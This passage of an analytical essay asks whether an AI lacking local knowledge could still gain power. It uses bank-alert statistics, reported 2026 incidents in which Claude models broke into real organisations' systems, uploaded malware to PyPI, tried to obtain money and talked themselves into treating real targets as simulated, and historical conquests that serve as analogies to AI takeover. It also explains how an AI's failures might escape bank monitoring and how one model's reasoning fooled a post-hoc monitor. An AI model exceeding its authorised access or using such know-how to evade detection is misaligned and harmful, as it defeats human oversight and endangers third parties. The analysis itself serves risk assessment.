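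Both studies support the critics. An AI may be able to approach thousands of clients, so losing one hardly matters, but if all the clients pay into one account and the bank closes it, the AI loses its whole income. Earning money therefore passes the fourth test for a forgiving step, but keeping it fails because one failure can bring down the rest.

The studies are more than a decade old, and cryptocurrency has since become a common way to pay without a bank. This helps an AI only when the people it pays accept cryptocurrency. Most landlords and employees want ordinary money, and exchanging cryptocurrency for it generally requires another identity check.

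The critics can't assume, however, that ignorance causes the bottleneck. Levchenko and colleagues studied established businesses, and the thieves in Florêncio and Herley's paper already knew how to steal passwords. Payment was hard even for these experienced people, so an AI could know a great deal about banking and still have trouble with payment.

### What happens after an alert

A blocked account counts as a visible failure only if someone notices the problem, traces it to an AI and acts on it. Banks are good at noticing problems. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for American bank examiners, describes how a bank should decide, after an alert, whether to file a report, and then keep monitoring the customer. Computers generate many of the alerts, and employees have to sort them.

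Few alerts lead banks to report suspicious activity. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby group, banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many suspicious activity reports concerned behaviour that was unusual but lawful, and that they often left out information investigators needed.

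American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 financial year. According to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people that year whom it could link to financial firms' reports, or about one for every 800 reports. Combining this ratio with the 2017 survey gives roughly one arrest for every 20,000 alerts. If the same odds applied to an AI, setting off 100 alerts would carry about a 0.5% chance of an FBI arrest.

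This calculation is very rough. It mixes different years and leaves out every other police force, and several reports may concern one person. A beginner's alerts are also probably more serious than average. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, though, the AI would still be much more likely to lose its account than to attract a criminal investigation.

An unknown AI has a further advantage because these reports mostly help with investigations that are already under way. In 88.6% of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, at least one report had already been filed about the main suspect. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. Police can find a great deal in the records once they suspect someone, but they would have no reason to search for an AI they didn't suspect.

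Tracing a failed identity check to an AI is the least likely step in exposing it. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases analysis of identity-related suspicious activity* (2024) reports that about 41% of suspicious activity reports filed in 2021 involved suspicions about identity, covering $212 billion in transactions. A bank employee who saw another false document would therefore probably take it for ordinary fraud.

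Investigators could still notice a pattern if many copies of an AI made the same mistake, as they did when the laptops of North Korean IT workers turned up in the same houses. But banks would have to share information with one another for this to happen. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to do so, but only about 1.4% of the reports in the 2025 financial year mentioned such sharing. Copies of an AI might therefore make similar mistakes at several banks for some time before anyone connected the mistakes.

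The critics are probably right that ignorance would make an AI lose accounts, and sometimes all the money in them. But they have much less reason to expect that society would get a warning about AI from these losses.

### Break-ins that the victims missed

Several incidents in 2026 show how long real mistakes by AI systems can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find secret information in a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

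The models were wrong even about where they were, yet they gained access using simple, well-known techniques. The attack clearly supports the view that an AI can succeed at early steps despite such ignorance. But the models were trying to steal information rather than earn money, so they faced few of the checks that a bank would have made.

Anthropic found all three incidents on July 24, although the earliest dated from April and the evidence had been in its own records for months. It had started looking only the day before, after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing.

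A fourth incident took longer to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real target in January. Anthropic missed this in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, and discovered it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

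In all four cases, as with ROME, the developer found out from its own logs. These models did not try to hide what they had done, and one that tried to might have gone undetected for longer.

Only one of the incidents quickly triggered an outside security system. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry for programs written in the language Python, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it within about an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new software. As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody at the registry knew that an AI was responsible until Anthropic told them.

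The model had to sign up with the registry before it could upload anything, and this was harder for it than the break-ins. It needed an email account to sign up. It thought it needed a phone number to get one, and it needed money to get the number. It tried several ways of getting money, but all of them failed. The model had settled on its plan by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions, but it published the software only at around the 1,400th, after finding a free way to register.

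This partly confirms that payment is a bottleneck, even for one of the most capable models of 2026. It also shows that a sign-up process can allow repeated failures. The model spent hours on failed attempts to register, but Anthropic doesn't mention anyone investigating them.

The model had evidence that the systems were real but explained it away, so a lack of information was not the main cause of its mistake. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real after only about 1% of its actions, and once it talked itself out of the idea immediately afterwards. Claudius similarly ignored what its customers told it about the office.

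Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in four separate runs, when it attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In every run it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on, in some cases because it assumed that the company must be part of the exercise. This was a shared-cause failure, because the same coincidence misled the model each time. Three years earlier, the far less capable GPT-4 agent had similarly confused two people with the same name.

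The incidents became fully visible failures once Anthropic knew about them. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, told the affected organisations and later gave METR access to investigate. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they had been reckless.

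Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, reported by an outside tester. On August 4, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. This time, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic has also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. The monitors that can block a model while it is working reliably detect this kind of behaviour. Others read the model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or recklessness. These caught two of the incidents but missed the upload by Mythos 5, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated was so persuasive that the monitor reached the same conclusion.

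## Did conquistadors and chartered companies gain power with little local knowledge?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests by small groups of newly arrived strangers to argue that a small AI might take over the world without overwhelming power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men and soon captured the emperor, Atahualpa. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, yet within ten years he seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

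### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had slightly better technology and slightly more cunning than their opponents, but "very little data about the world when the conquest begins". Cortés set out after hearing rumours of a rich empire, without knowing what weapons or tactics he would face. Pizarro and Afonso knew more, but still had to find out who held power, what the local customs were and who was fighting whom. Kokotajlo compares them to an AI that has escaped from its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its creators. He writes that such an AI might still be pretty dangerous if it were good at learning.

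Kokotajlo therefore accepts that the conquistadors needed knowledge, and argues only that they could start without it. He credits much of their success to experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had dealt with unfamiliar peoples many times and their opponents had not. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico without him, although they would have known the country far better than he did. This is a guess, but it gets some support from the history of Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades and had never overthrown them with local knowledge alone.

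Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian, that he had read only encyclopedia articles when he wrote the essay, and that one set of cases doesn't prove anything about AI. He denies cherry-picking the cases. He says he already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and then found Afonso. He also argues that the conquistadors didn't fail many times for each success, because the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell. His successful prediction is some evidence of a pattern, but he was looking for another success, so his search couldn't show how many expeditions failed.

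Several readers objected that disease, not skill, had defeated the Aztecs and Incas. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. He points out that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor Montezuma hostage, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He also argues that if an epidemic killed 90% of an opponent 10,000 times the invaders' size, the invaders would still have to defeat an opponent 1,000 times their size.

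One critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders. The reply is most convincing for Peru. An epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. A newcomer can find allies during a civil war without understanding the country very well.

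### How Cortés came to know Mexico

Cortés could draw on what two earlier expeditions from Cuba had learned about the coast. In 1517, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán. Around half died, mostly in fights with the Maya, and Hernández de Córdoba died of his wounds soon after returning. But the survivors brought back gold and two captives to train as interpreters. In 1518, Juan de Grijalva sailed further along the coast, traded for more gold and heard of a powerful empire inland. Cortés followed in 1519 with the pilot who had guided both voyages and several men who had sailed on them.

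His first interpreter, one of the two captives, ran away and urged the local Maya to attack, according to Bernal Díaz, who was on the expedition. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya since a shipwreck in 1511, served Cortés better. After a battle, Maya leaders gave Cortés a group of enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Cortés could then speak Spanish to Aguilar, who translated into Maya for Malintzin, who translated into Nahuatl.

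With their help, Cortés learned that many towns resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. He still wrongly expected the people of Tlaxcala to welcome an enemy of the Aztecs, and they fought him for about two weeks before agreeing to an alliance. By the time he met Montezuma in November 1519, he had spent about seven months on the Mexican mainland asking questions, and thousands of Tlaxcalans were travelling with him.

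The historian Matthew Restall thinks the Spaniards' allies deserve much more of the credit than they usually get. His *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) shows that African and native fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Many native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, with the Spaniards in a secondary role. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final attack on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army.

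In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards and not the other way around. Dyck considers it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. If Restall and Dyck are right, Cortés needed less local knowledge than a man planning a conquest alone, because the Tlaxcalans knew which towns might change sides and had their own reasons for using him and his horses, steel and cannons.

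Some scholars think Restall underrates those weapons. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton compares a mounted lancer to a tank and argues that the Aztecs and Incas had no effective defence against one. Superior weapons would have let the Spaniards survive some of their mistakes. But they had the same weapons in June 1520, when they lost hundreds of men fighting their way out of Tenochtitlan. They took the city only after rebuilding their alliances and blockading it for months.

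The Spaniards also had an established method. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) explains that the leader of an expedition was normally a respected veteran of the Americas, whose standard approach was to capture the local ruler and govern through him, as Spaniards had done since the conquest of the Canary Islands. Spanish chronicles treated the capture of Montezuma and Atahualpa as accepted practice. Cortés therefore arrived with a good deal of general knowledge about conquest, and people in Mexico gave him the situated knowledge he needed to apply it.

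Kokotajlo is impressed by how well the conquistadors judged strangers, but much of the evidence comes from men who had to persuade the king that they deserved land and titles, which gave them good reason to present routine methods as personal genius. Kirkus Reviews, describing a later book by Restall, notes that the story of Montezuma's timid surrender comes mostly from a letter Cortés wrote to the king. Restall portrays Montezuma as a shrewd ruler who thought he could use the Spaniards. Montezuma was wrong, but the Tlaxcalans tried the same thing and succeeded, at least for a time.

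### Pizarro and the Portuguese

Pizarro made two voyages along the Pacific coast before he invaded the Inca empire. On one of them, his men captured local boys and trained them as interpreters. He also consulted Cortés in Spain, while the Incas seem to have heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, came to meet him with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants, and the Spaniards ambushed them.

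Pizarro couldn't read, so he learned none of this from books. *The Colonial Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2023) links areas of Spanish America to the men who conquered them. Pizarro's share is the largest, at about 18%. Cortés, who had gone to university, is third with about 11%.

When the Portuguese first reached India by sea in 1498, Vasco da Gama's men prayed in a Hindu temple because they took it for a church, and officials in Calicut laughed at the cheap gifts he had brought for their ruler. Neither mistake did much lasting harm. Da Gama went home with a small cargo of spices and knowledge of the route, and Portugal sent a much larger fleet in 1500.

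Afonso benefited from this experience, and he also had local informants. Timoji, a Hindu sea captain, told him that Goa's defences were weak and persuaded him to attack it in 1510. Afonso took the city, lost it within months and captured it again that November. Before he attacked Malacca in 1511, Portuguese prisoners there sent him letters about the city. He failed to take Aden in 1513 and so never closed the Red Sea to rival traders, which means Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed his plan by that year.

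By the time they did anything decisive, Kokotajlo's three conquerors all knew much more than their countrymen had known on first contact. Much of that knowledge came from the experiences of other people, who often died gaining it.

### How many expeditions failed

Asked about failures during a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same end. If we count only those two men as successes, his guess implies a success rate of 14% to 25%. The true rate could be higher, because this leaves out many smaller conquests, or lower, because he was guessing.

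Besley and Reynal-Querol come closest to a systematic count. From a historical atlas that lists 107 main conquerors, 85 of whom conquered land in what is now Spanish-speaking Latin America, they identify 25 "principal conquerors" in that region. The ratio of 25 to 85, or 29%, isn't a success rate, because some of the others conquered land on behalf of a principal conqueror, and two of the 25 aren't in the atlas's list. The economists also deliberately left out failed expeditions because they were studying the lasting effects of conquest. Such an atlas would be unlikely to include parties that vanished without founding anything.

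The economists support Kokotajlo on one point, describing the early conquerors as "largely ignorant" of the territories they were invading. Royal contracts often defined a territory by little more than its latitude and longitude. But the economists are mainly concerned with land and climate, and a conqueror who knew nothing about a region's soil could still have an interpreter who knew its politics.

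The table compares eight well-known expeditions. They are not a random sample, so it can't give a success rate.

| Expedition | What its leader knew about the place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | Almost nothing | About half the men died |
| Grijalva, Gulf of Mexico, 1518 | What the 1517 survivors reported | He returned with gold and news of an empire |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519 | What both voyages had found, and soon much more from interpreters | He conquered the Aztec empire |
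| Narváez, Florida, 1527 | Very little | Four men reached Mexico City |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | What he had seen on two earlier voyages | He conquered the Inca empire |
| Alvarado, northern Inca lands, 1534 | Little, despite long experience elsewhere | He crossed the Andes and found rivals in control |
| Mendoza, River Plate, 1535 | What a few explorers had reported | Most of the men died within a year |
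| La Salle, Gulf of Mexico, 1684 | Where the Mississippi ended, but not its longitude | The colony collapsed |

Pánfilo de Narváez was an experienced conquistador. He had helped to conquer Cuba, and in 1520 he led the force that its governor sent to arrest Cortés, who defeated him. He set out for Florida in 1527 with about 600 men, some of whom deserted on the way. After landing, he sent his ships to look for a harbour and marched inland with his men, and the ships and the land party never found each other again. In the territory of the Apalachee people, he held a local chief hostage, much as Cortés had held Montezuma, but Apalachee warriors attacked him the next day.

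Capturing the ruler probably worked in Mexico and Peru because each emperor commanded officials who were used to obeying him. Where power was less centralised, an invader gained less by capturing one man. Narváez knew how to seize a ruler, but he didn't know enough about Florida to see that this wouldn't help him there. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that local groups in Africa and Brazil sometimes played Europeans off against each other, and that a quick takeover was impossible there.

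Most of Pánfilo de Narváez's men drowned, starved or died of disease. The four who reached Mexico City in 1536 had spent years among the peoples of the Gulf coast. One of them, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, survived by trading between groups and later by working as a healer, and he learned several languages. As the four walked west, crowds of local people guided and fed them. By then they had lost nearly all their weapons and equipment, so they survived largely because of what they had learned and the people who helped them.

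Pedro de Alvarado was even more experienced. He had sailed with Grijalva, fought beside Cortés and invaded Guatemala. When he tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, he led his party, which included many enslaved native people, over the Andes in the snow, and many of them froze to death. According to Dyck, Alvarado then found that one of Pizarro's partners had already founded a Spanish town there. Despite his long experience of conquest, he did not know the mountain passes or his rivals' movements.

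The French explorer René-Robert Cavelier de La Salle reached the mouth of the Mississippi by canoe in 1682. He sailed from France two years later with about 300 people to found a colony there, but he had no reliable way to measure longitude and landed some 400 miles too far west, in what is now Texas. He searched for the river until some of his own men murdered him in 1687. This was a shared-cause failure, because everyone in the colony relied on the same wrong location for the river.

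Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the River Plate began just as badly. Kicza writes that disease, hunger and attacks killed most of its members within a year, including Mendoza. The survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní, who were under constant attack from their neighbours and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. With Guaraní help, the survivors founded Asunción and became fairly prosperous. They survived because they had found people who knew the country and wanted them there, not because they had become better informed themselves.

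### Who paid for the mistakes

A failed conquest could ruin the man who led it while doing little harm to the king of Spain. Leaders usually sold or mortgaged their property to pay for an expedition, and Kicza notes that they often set out deeply in debt. World History Encyclopedia says they had a small chance of reaching the Americas, surviving and getting home. The king paid little or nothing and took a fifth of the gains. A historian whom Besley and Reynal-Querol quote compares his share to a tax on lottery winnings.

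If each expedition had a 10% chance of success, a king who authorised 20 of them would have an 88% chance of at least one success, though each leader would have a 90% chance of failing. These invented figures show how ignorance could ruin most of the people who took part in a conquest without stopping it.

This worked only because later expeditions learned from the failures of earlier ones, which could take a very long time. The Spanish needed more than 150 years to conquer the Canary Islands. Kicza records numerous defeats there and several complete withdrawals before the last island surrendered in 1496. But the Aztecs and the Incas had never heard of the islanders' victories, so they got no warning from them.

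Japan was better informed when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade. The Dutch had warned its government that the ships were coming, and its leading officials stayed away during the negotiations. Japan had to sign unequal treaties, but no foreign power conquered it. Its size, its relative unity and America's limited aims probably mattered more than the warning.

### The East India Company

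The English East India Company, founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, eventually ruled much of India. It first tried force there in 1686, when its directors in London sent warships and several hundred soldiers against the Mughal Empire. The Company lost most of its trading posts in Bengal, and a Mughal fleet besieged its base at Bombay. In 1690 its envoys begged the emperor Aurangzeb for forgiveness and agreed to pay a large fine.

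Aurangzeb then let the Company go back to trading, which brought silver into his empire. He could have expelled it, but he seems to have thought a humbled trading company more useful than none. The Company survived a highly visible mistake because the emperor it had attacked still wanted its business.

In 1757 the Company fought the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, at Plassey. Robert Clive commanded about 3,100 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. But he had already joined a plot with the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, and with several of Siraj's commanders. One of them, Mir Jafar, kept his troops out of the battle. The Company lost about 20 men, Mir Jafar became ruler, and within eight years the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

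The Company had learned a lot since 1690. It had borrowed money from Bengal's bankers and relied on Indian brokers to buy cloth, so its officials knew who was rich, who was in debt and who hated whom. William Watts, who negotiated much of the plot, ran a trading post close to the capital and spoke the languages he needed. In wars against the French in southern India, the Company had also found that small, well-drilled forces could defeat much larger ones, and that it could gain by supporting one claimant to a throne against another.

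Relying on other people's knowledge was still risky. A merchant named Omichund, who carried messages between the plotters, threatened to expose them unless they promised him a fortune. Clive tricked him with a false treaty. Even on the morning of the battle, Clive didn't know whether Mir Jafar would keep his word.

However, the Mughal Empire had also weakened between the two wars. Aurangzeb had died in 1707, his successors had lost control of provinces such as Bengal, and a Persian army had plundered Delhi in 1739. So in 1757 the Company was fighting a single province with a divided court. The Company also already had some knowledge of India in 1686, after more than 70 years of trading there. Historians disagree about whether the Company or the Bengali plotters took the lead in 1757. If the Bengalis did, the Company needed less knowledge to win than its long preparation might suggest.

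### Which view the cases favour

These cases mostly favour the view that newcomers can learn or borrow what they lack. Cortés, Pizarro, Afonso and Clive all began their decisive campaigns with help from people who knew the country, while Narváez and La Salle failed because they lacked facts that local people could have told them. The defenders of takeover stories also have some support, because da Gama survived his blunders and even the Company survived its first war. The critics are right about many individual expeditions, in which ignorance killed people within months.

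Eight expeditions, a few Portuguese campaigns and one company are too few cases to measure how much knowledge matters. They also aren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés and both followed the same Spanish routine. Kokotajlo chose his cases because they succeeded, and the failures are famous partly because somebody survived to describe them. Neither group includes any party that disappeared completely.

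Being human also helped the newcomers. They could marry into ruling families, eat with their hosts and swear oaths that both sides took seriously. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a great king. He thinks an AI might gain power through similar diplomacy, by advising one group of people in a conflict with others until the AI is the real ruler.

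He credits the conquistadors' judgement largely to experience, which is a problem for this comparison because he accepts that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience. We can't use the historical cases to test that suggestion, because his three commanders all had experienced people to learn from.
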